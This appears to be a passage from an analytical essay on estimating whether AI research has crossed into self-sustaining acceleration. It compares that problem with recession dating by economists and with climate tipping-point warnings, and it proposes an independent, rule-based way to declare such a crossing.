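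A longer slowdown would be a better test if companies stopped adding staff and chips but kept using AI for research. If progress kept speeding up for a year under those conditions, the acceleration would be difficult to explain unless AI had crossed the threshold. If companies slowed down by restricting AI's role in research instead, they would weaken the feedback loop being tested and learn much less. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call.

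### What should lower the estimate

The estimate should fall if more capable AI and more AI labour stop adding to research output. Suppose that in autumn 2027 Anthropic's pace were still only twice its old pace, even though its inputs had kept tripling each year. With an error of 25%, that result would be about a fifth as likely for a loop that reached the threshold in October 2025 as for a loop half as strong, which would lower an estimate of 20% to about 5%. The result would be weaker evidence against a crossing in mid-2027, because the effects would have had little time to appear.

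A flat pace can be unsurprising even after a large rise in AI labour. If spending on AI labour rose from 0.2% to 20% of the research budget while other inputs stayed the same, total research effort would rise by only about 25%, assuming the company spends its money well. If AI labour reached half of the budget, effort would roughly double, and a flat pace would be much stronger evidence against a crossing.

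The estimate should also fall if there are signs that compute is already holding back research, such as growing queues for experiments, managers who value extra chips far more than extra researchers, and companies moving compute from AI agents back to experiments. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports research suggesting that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. If so, AI would first find the improvements that need little compute, and progress would then slow unless the supply of chips grew.

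A limit that applies much later should change the present estimate very little. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines one formula in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI could speed up software progress only about 30-fold at today's level of compute. Research could still accelerate greatly before reaching that limit. The estimates by Whitfill and Wu are too inconsistent to show whether compute already limits research much more tightly.

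Progress confined to easily checked tasks would be evidence mainly against a broad acceleration. METR measured Anthropic's speed-up on tasks of this kind, and Chan and colleagues note that existing tests of AI research ability mostly cover software engineering. New tests could track how well models generate research ideas and choose between them. If those scores stayed flat while coding scores rose sharply, AI might still be accelerating its own progress at optimising algorithms. But someone who gave a 20% chance to any self-sustaining acceleration, and thought it half likely that such an acceleration would be confined to easily checked tasks, would give a broad one only 10%.

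## Why can these estimates not be checked like ordinary forecasts?

Forecasters normally check their probabilities against how often the predicted events happen. For example, a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about ten of the hundred days for which they gave a 10% chance of rain. The claim that AI has crossed the threshold is a single case, so there is no frequency to compare the estimate with, and people may never learn for certain whether the claim is true.

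### What a score can show

The Brier rule, a common way to score a forecast, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If AI has not crossed the threshold, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04. If it has, they score 0.81 and 0.64. Even if 20% was the right probability on the evidence, the person who said 10% would have an 80% chance of getting the better score.

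The Brier rule is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect the best (lowest) score when they state what they believe. Someone who believes 20% expects to score 0.16 by saying so (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04), 0.17 by saying 10%, and 0.20 by saying 0%. If the rule did not square errors, the same person would expect 0.32 by saying 20% and 0.20 by saying 0%, so the rule would reward false certainty.

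A proper rule encourages honesty, but a single score is still mostly luck. Suppose someone gives many events a 10% chance, and we want to know whether such events really happen 10% of the time or 20%. With the usual settings, a 5% risk of a false alarm (two-sided) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of cases needed is:

((1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 85

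We would expect about 8 or 9 events in 85 cases at the lower rate and 17 at the higher one. The cases must also be independent. If 85 people answer the same question, there is still only one outcome, and forecasts on 85 questions that all depend on the speed of AI progress will tend to be right or wrong together.

Counting correct predictions is not enough to judge calibration, which also depends on how confident the forecaster was. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would show good calibration if the claims were made with 50% confidence, but poor calibration if they were made with 80%.

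### Obstacles that better practice could remove

Forecasters have not agreed on what would settle the question. Even for the simpler question of when AI doubles the pace of progress, Redwood Research found that estimates of how much faster a company's staff would have to work differ widely. Greenblatt, who works there, estimates about five times as fast, and he thinks the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight. Anthropic's wording in April implied roughly forty. If a study found a true tenfold gain, that would be enough to double the pace of progress under the first two figures but far too little under the third.

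People who write forecasting questions can solve this problem by stating in advance what the criterion is and who will apply it. They should also settle the format of the question. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that answers in one survey differed greatly depending on whether researchers asked for the probability of an event by a given year or for the year at which it reached a given probability.

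A forecast that depends on a company's own criterion can become impossible to check if the company drops that criterion. A survey of 421 people by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion during 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI dropped the category in April, so the question never got an answer. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) avoided this problem for some of its questions by asking about unprecedented rises and falls in global energy consumption. Outsiders can observe these changes without a laboratory's help, but they might happen years after AI crosses the threshold, or not at all.

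Forecasters also share data and models. Greenblatt describes his method of converting uplift into overall progress as basically a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported and cites Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 in support, so anyone who counts both opinions partly counts Greenblatt twice. If the errors of k forecasters have an average correlation of r, averaging their estimates reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

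k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. Organisers could lower the correlation by collecting estimates before forecasters see one another's, and by giving each person different evidence. Varying the evidence would help less if it all still came from Anthropic.

Companies' control over the evidence is a commercial and legal obstacle that companies or governments could remove. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's later assessment was heavily redacted. In a statement on that assessment, reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's McCandlish mentions the company's commitment to admit embedded outside evaluators.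 These evaluators would make the estimates easier to check only if they could publish enough for others to test their conclusions. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full assessment.

### Obstacles that would remain

Even with better access, researchers would have to infer whether AI has crossed the threshold, and their methods for doing so can stop working as AI improves. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) called the organisation's randomised trial of AI tools a promising method for early warning of automated research. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the method as unreliable. Some developers had held back tasks. Many were also now running several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured how much work they got done.

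Trend estimates have a similar weakness when the data start too late. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of the four measures it examined, but the data for that measure covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change.

There are also no earlier crossings to count. A forecaster can estimate a company's chance of failure by starting from how often similar companies have failed, but nobody has a list of AI systems that crossed the threshold and others that came close. Forecasting benchmarks do not make up for this missing record. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that the questions resolved so far on one such benchmark are mostly those with the shortest horizons, while the forecasting firm's clients tend to ask about novel situations with little data.

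The most important predictions are also the last to be resolved. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades the predictions of a 2024 essay on the path to superintelligence. It marks as wrong the claim that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, but it still lists the intelligence explosion that the essay placed in 2027–29 as "Pending". If AI is crossing the threshold now, a clear answer might take years with weak feedback, and with strong feedback it might come only when little time is left to act on it.

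Finally, a forecast can change what happens. If a 40% forecast persuades companies to restrict AI's role in research and AI then doesn't cross the threshold, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Forecasters can attach a condition, such as "if nobody deliberately slows development", but they can't score the forecast if the condition fails. An estimate of whether AI has already crossed the threshold largely avoids this problem, because publishing it can't change the past. It could still affect what companies disclose, but that effect isn't inevitable. Some participants in the 2025 survey expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, because the scores would attract scrutiny. Companies reported more progress than these participants expected.

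### How forecasts on related questions have fared

The 2025 survey has the broadest set of results here. AI Digest recruited most participants through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with Epoch AI's account of what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
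| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

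The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks. They expected too little progress in hacking and computer use, and too much in fixing software bugs. They made their largest errors outside the benchmarks, underestimating revenue by nearly half and overestimating public concern threefold. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to High, which it did. Comparing the median forecasts with the outcomes measures accuracy rather than calibration, and some of the outcomes are also uncertain. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66% after publication, and the RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

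The scenario *AI 2027* initially looked too fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on its numerical predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace. The group had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. But OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the group preferred to weight by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute.

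Part of the grade depended on an outcome the group could only estimate. It had assumed more uplift in early 2025 than it later thought realistic, partly because METR had not yet published its trial showing a slowdown. When it lowered that starting point, it also lowered its estimate for the end of the year, and the prediction appeared behind schedule. The AI Futures Project (2026) later said this arguably made the grade too harsh.

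By November 2026 the same scenario no longer looked too fast. In it, AI speeds up software research 1.9-fold by the end of that year. METR also arrived at 1.9, but its figure is for the overall pace of progress in Anthropic's models and includes causes other than AI. METR's findings imply that AI may have roughly doubled the pace of software progress, close to the scenario's figure. Mowshowitz judges that METR's result puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

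Forecasts of how long a task AI can complete have recently been too low. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that four leading models released in 2025 reached the predicted task lengths one to three months early. Cotra, who came third of 421 participants in the 2025 survey, made new forecasts on 14 January 2026. By the next month, her software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative" to her, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

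Greenblatt's case is less clear. Mowshowitz says Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The closest match in Greenblatt's own writing is *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which puts the speed-up at about 1.15 or 1.2. But that is an estimate for the start of April, not a forecast for the year, and it covers only AI's contribution. The comparable figure from METR's work in October is about 1.6, not 1.9.

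Whether Greenblatt's April estimate was wrong depends on how much changed over the next six months. By his formula, with two-thirds of progress coming from algorithms, an uplift of 1.55 speeds up progress by a factor of 1.18, and a speed-up of 1.6 requires an uplift of about 3.2. So researchers' uplift would have had to roughly double between April and October. The models improved enough to make that possible, but it would be a fast rise, so probably either his estimate was somewhat low or METR's is somewhat high.

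Greenblatt has acknowledged clearer errors. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he said he had expected progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster. He had also thought AI could handle software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests if the results were easy to check, but raised that factor to around twenty. He raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

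These errors went in both directions. In 2025, experts expected AI tools to help some experienced developers, who instead worked more slowly with them. Several prominent forecasts made in early 2026 soon looked too cautious. Raising every estimate because the latest surprises were upward would have made the forecasts for SWE-bench and early-2025 productivity worse.

### Does forecasting skill carry over?

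Skill at predicting benchmark scores or revenue probably carries over in part to estimates of whether AI has crossed the threshold. Those predictions require knowledge of how companies train models, what they spend and what they choose to publish, and the same knowledge helps in judging whether a reported uplift is realistic. Someone with Cotra's record deserves more attention on these questions than someone who has never made a forecast that others could check.

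But a good score for 2025 is weak evidence for a participant's long-term view. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored only slightly worse than those who expected it later, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Crossing the threshold may also change the process that forecasters have learned to predict. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, writes that automated AI research would lead into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". Greenblatt's error on easily checked tasks is a small example. He expected the length of tasks that AI can complete to start growing faster than exponentially at some point, but on these tasks it did so sooner than his median forecast.

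The growth models suggest that Clark's point applies more to the later stages of an acceleration than to the crossing itself. Progress would look almost the same just above the threshold as just below it, so good forecasters could keep predicting benchmark scores accurately through a crossing without being able to tell that it had happened. Their record is useful for estimating quantities such as uplift and the pace of progress, but much less useful for converting those quantities into a probability of a crossing, because nobody has ever received feedback on such a conversion.

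### Should anyone give a number?

The best argument against giving a probability is that people repeat numbers without the definitions and assumptions behind them. Forecasters who can't be proved wrong also risk little by exaggerating. METR gave a range for how much faster Anthropic's models improve and a rough guess at AI's share of that acceleration, but no probability that it sustains itself. That is sensible for an evaluator whose main contribution is measurement. Anyone who has not decided which threshold they mean should also avoid giving a probability.

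Most other people have to judge how likely a crossing is, even if they refuse to give a number. A government does so when it decides whether to demand access to company data, as does a laboratory when it decides whether to restrict AI agents. If officials only call a crossing "possible", one may mean 2% and another 40%, and neither will notice the disagreement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defends forecasting on similar grounds, arguing that deferring to experts doesn't settle the question because they disagree and most seem not to have thought deeply about it.

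A range adds useful information if the forecaster explains what varies within it. The growth model gave 1% to 59% depending on its inputs. Someone who settles on 20% after seeing that spread should expect to revise it far more than someone whose 20% comes from hundreds of similar cases. Greenblatt, whose estimate had just doubled, helpfully warns that his guesses are "reflectively unstable". But a range can't replace a central estimate, because a decision-maker who hears only "1% to 59%" can justify almost any policy.

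Giving a number also lets people say in advance what would change their minds. Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe Anthropic's staff really worked four times as fast, his median for AI that automates coding would move from four years away to about 1.3. Two people who give 10% and 50% for a crossing could each publish the pace they expect from Anthropic's models in late 2027, assuming that staff and chips keep growing at their recent rates. Readers could then score those forecasts even if nobody ever establishes whether AI had crossed the threshold in 2026.

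## How do other fields date turning points they cannot see directly?

Economists also have to judge whether a hidden change has already happened, because a recession begins months before anyone can be sure of it. Unlike people who study AI, they eventually get an official date to compare their probabilities with. Climate scientists have the harder task of inferring from past measurements how close an ice sheet or an ocean current is to an irreversible change.

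### How a recession gets its date

In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) dates the start and end of recessions. It defines a recession as a significant decline in activity across the economy that lasts more than a few months, so nobody can be certain of one in its first month. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008) still listed November 2001, the start of an expansion, as the latest turning point. Almost eleven months later, NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) dated the start of a recession to December 2007.

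The evidence was mixed even then. Payroll employment had fallen every month since December 2007, but the usual measure of GDP had risen in the first two quarters of 2008. The committee has no fixed rule about which secondary measures count, so it had to use judgement. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (Sikand and Zhang, 2026) reports that between 1979 and 2021 the committee announced recessions an average of 6.3 months after they began.

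### A recession probability in real time

A regime-switching model gives a probability of recession sooner. It assumes that the economy is always in one of two hidden states, recession or expansion, and that each tends to persist and produces different data. *Calling Recessions in Real Time* (Hamilton, 2010) explains the idea using GDP alone. Annualised growth averaged −1.2% in recession quarters and 4.5% in expansion quarters, and about a fifth of all quarters were in recessions. Growth of 1% is about equally likely in either state, so by itself it raises the probability of a recession only from 20% to 21%.

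The previous quarter provides more information. An expansion quarter was followed by another 95% of the time, and a recession quarter by another 78% of the time. If the economy grew by 6% last quarter, there is only a 7.4% chance that it was in recession then. Before the new figure arrives, the chance of a recession this quarter is therefore:

0.074 × 0.78 + 0.926 × 0.05 ≈ 10%

Growth of 1% then raises it to just 11%. Repeating the calculation every quarter gives a running probability.

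The economists Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger date recessions from four monthly series: industrial production, personal income, sales and employment. They assume that one hidden business-cycle factor affects all four series, and that each series also moves on its own. The factor's growth depends on whether the economy is in recession. They declare a recession once its estimated probability has been above 80% for three months in a row, then date its start to the earliest month above 50%.

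Piger had been publishing the model's probabilities since August 2006, so the next recession tested the model in real time. The probability first passed 50% in his report of 1 November 2008. It reached 99.2% with the September data, then fell to 16.1% for October, a false sign that the recession might be over. The rule would have identified the recession on 1 January 2009, a month after the committee's announcement and about a year after the recession began, and would have dated its start to February 2008.

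Chauvet's web page *real time probabilities of recession* explains that a less cautious rule, acting on a single month above 50%, gives the quickest signal but more false positives. It also reports a test of a related model on the data available at the time. The model would have signalled two of the four recessions between 1980 and 2001 before the committee announced them, and the other two at about the same time.

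Some other models detected the recession much faster in 2008, but Hamilton doesn't trust them to do so again. One that he co-wrote used employment data from 48 states and, by April, put the probability of a national recession near 100%. He attributes that high probability to the model's assumption that the states provide independent evidence once shared recessions are accounted for.

### The false alarm of 2024

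The economist Claudia Sahm designed a simpler rule as a trigger for government stimulus. As defined by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. *The Sahm Rule Trigger*, from the Congressional Research Service, reports that the rule signaled all nine recessions since 1960 by their fourth month. It also gave two signals before a recession had started, and one in 1976 when none followed. If the two early signals count as false, nine of the twelve were correct.

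The rule signalled a recession again in July 2024. On the day of the jobs report that triggered it, Sahm said she was not concerned that the economy was in recession (Daniel, *This recession indicator is flashing red*, 2024). She appears to have been right, since the committee had dated no new recession by the end of 2025, and WTOP News' *Recession 2026* (2026) reported that the economy was still growing in early June 2026. By 2 December the indicator was back at 0.00 (EconoTimes, *US recession gauges show no signals on Dec. 2*, 2026).

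Economists can learn from a false alarm because they eventually find out that it was false. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) describes a method that sets its alarm threshold using past data. After a slowdown wrongly set off an early warning, the method raised the threshold enough that the same slowdown would no longer trigger it.

### Why fitting the past is not enough

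Sikand and Zhang tested nearly 11 million combinations of GDP indicators and alarm thresholds. Of these, 137,457 identified all 12 recessions between 1947 and 2021 without a false alarm. Testing against 12 past recessions therefore rules out almost 99% of the combinations, but those that remain could still give conflicting signals about the next one.

Some models that looked excellent on past data have failed in live use. From 1988, James Stock and Mark Watson published monthly recession probabilities from a model that fitted earlier recessions well. Throughout the recession of 1990–91, the model kept forecasting that no recession was coming. One of its indicators, the gap between interest rates on company and government debt, had jumped before every earlier recession in their data but barely moved this time. Their estimate of the economy's current state did better, signalling a recession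 by November 1990. Hamilton thinks their record would have looked good if they had focused on recognising turning points after they happened.

Economists also have to test their models on the figures that were available at the time. GDP figures published at the end of 2002 show three consecutive quarters of decline in 2001. The figures available in January 2002, when that recession was already over, showed the decline much less clearly. Chauvet and Hamilton's GDP model was considerably less reliable when they tested it on data as first released. Archives such as the St. Louis Fed's *Recession Probabilities* allow such tests by keeping old versions of each series.

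### Early warnings in the climate

A climate tipping point is a critical threshold beyond which part of the Earth system changes its long-term behaviour, often because of amplifying feedback. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) gives the collapse of major ice sheets and the shutdown of major ocean currents as examples. Early-warning methods assume that a system recovers from small disturbances more slowly as it gets closer to such a threshold. A simple model of this is:

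deviation next year = a × deviation this year + random shock

If a is 0.5, half of a disturbance is gone after one year. If a is 0.9, it takes between six and seven years for half to disappear, and the variance is about four times as large because the shocks accumulate. Researchers therefore look for a rise in both a and the variance. Some also extrapolate the trend in a to the date when it would reach 1 and the system would stop recovering.

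That date is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that *a* appears to have risen from 0.70 to 0.80 in 50 years. At that pace it would reach 1 after another 100 years. If the true rise was 0.05, it would take another 200 years to reach 1, and if it was 0.15, about 67. Ben-Yami and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the uncertainties in real climate data are too large to predict tipping times reliably.

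The signals have had some success with ancient climate shifts. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes a study of Pacific sediments that gave an excellent prediction of the shift from a tropical to an icehouse climate about 34 million years ago. But if researchers pick records because they know a shift followed, their tests can't show how often the same signals appear without one.

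A system can also tip without the expected warning. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) explains that random disturbances can push a system over the boundary even if outside conditions stay the same. It adds that the ocean collapses seen in simulations may be temporary responses rather than lasting switches between two stable states. Similarly, a growth spurt in AI research can at first look like self-sustaining acceleration.

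Burtsev's model of AI progress has a counterpart to this slowing recovery. Under the same assumptions as before about difficulty and cycle length, an extra gain in AI's research ability loses half its effect in under two years if the model's reproduction number is 0.5, but in about ten years if it is 0.9. Slower fading would therefore be a warning sign. But measuring it would require a record much longer than ten years, and AI coding agents have been in wide use for only about two.

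### What AI lacks

Economists can check their recession probabilities because they have a dozen past recessions, an accepted body that dates them, and data preserved as they stood at the time. Researchers estimating whether AI has crossed the threshold have no past crossings to check against, and no body whose verdict most people would accept. They have some of the data, since companies publish dated documents on their models, but most internal figures are secret and published ones can change. Epoch AI, for example, raised a benchmark result for 2025 after first reporting it.

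A dating committee for AI would also have a harder task than NBER's. A recession is an actual decline, so waiting a year usually settles whether there was one. As long as companies keep adding staff and chips, an AI committee would have to estimate whether the threshold had been crossed, even with complete data and several years of hindsight.

### Practising on artificial histories

Researchers can test an estimator on simulated crossings when they have no past ones. They would use a growth model to generate many histories of AI progress, some with a crossing on a known date and some without. They would then add realistic measurement errors, apply the estimator, and record how often it detects the crossing and how late.

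The example below is an illustration, not a published test. It uses the earlier extension of Burtsev's equation to inputs that triple every year, with a loop strength of 1 for histories with a crossing and 0.5 for those without. The estimator reports a crossing if the measured pace exceeds a chosen alarm level. With lognormal measurement errors of about 25%, we can calculate the results without running the simulation.

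| Alarm level | Crossings detected after one year | Crossings detected after two years | False alarms after one year | False alarms after two years | Even chance of detection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times the old pace | 66% | 99% | 16% | 41% | 10 months |
| 2.3 times the old pace | 29% | 91% | 2% | 11% | 15 months |

The lower level detects a crossing about five months sooner but gives many more false alarms. A low level makes sense if an alarm only leads to an outside inspection, but a higher one is needed if an alarm would stop development.

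This test of the estimator assumes that the model is correct. If the loops below the threshold have a strength of 0.7 instead of 0.5, they make progress about 2.1 times as fast after two years, and false alarms at the higher level rise from 11% to about 36%. Researchers should therefore also test the estimator on histories generated by other models, including histories with delayed releases and missing company data, because a method that works on complete records may fail on the ones outsiders actually get. Climate research has a similar gap. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* finds that machine learning can detect tipping points in artificial data but that researchers have rarely tested it on real data.

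### Forecasts for the next few months and a rule fixed in advance

Forecasts of intermediate quantities can test the model against real data. Suppose Anthropic's old pace was 12 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and feedback started in October 2025. By the same equation, its best model would gain about 9 points between October 2026 and April 2027 with a loop of 0.5, 11 points with a loop of 0.7, and 14 points with a loop of 1. Forecasters could publish these predictions now and check them in spring 2027. A gain of 9 points would count against the strongest loop, but a gain of 12 would be inconclusive. Forecasts of research spending or the growth of computing power would help test the model's other inputs.

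People could also agree on a dating rule before the relevant data arrive. Hamilton argues for a mechanical rule in economics partly because it would keep politics out of the dating. NBER announced in December 1992, after the presidential election, that a recession had ended in March 1991. Nobody accused the committee of choosing the date for political reasons, but a mechanical rule would have removed the possibility. The argument is stronger here, because AI companies currently write, revise and apply their own thresholds.

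One possible rule, proposed here and based on Chauvet and Piger's, is for an independent body to publish its growth model and data sources in advance and then calculate the probability of a crossing every quarter. It would declare a crossing after three consecutive results above 80%, and date it to the first quarter in that run with a probability above 50%. It would withdraw the declaration after three results below 20%. The body would keep a copy of the data behind every result and say in advance what it would do if a company stopped supplying figures. Waiting for three results would delay a declaration by at least six months, and the percentages would first need testing on artificial histories.

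Even a rule that everyone accepted could give the wrong answer if its growth model was wrong. The body should also say in advance which direct evidence would overrule the calculation. For example, it could withdraw a declaration if well-run trials showed that AI research slowed whenever the number of staff and chips stopped growing.
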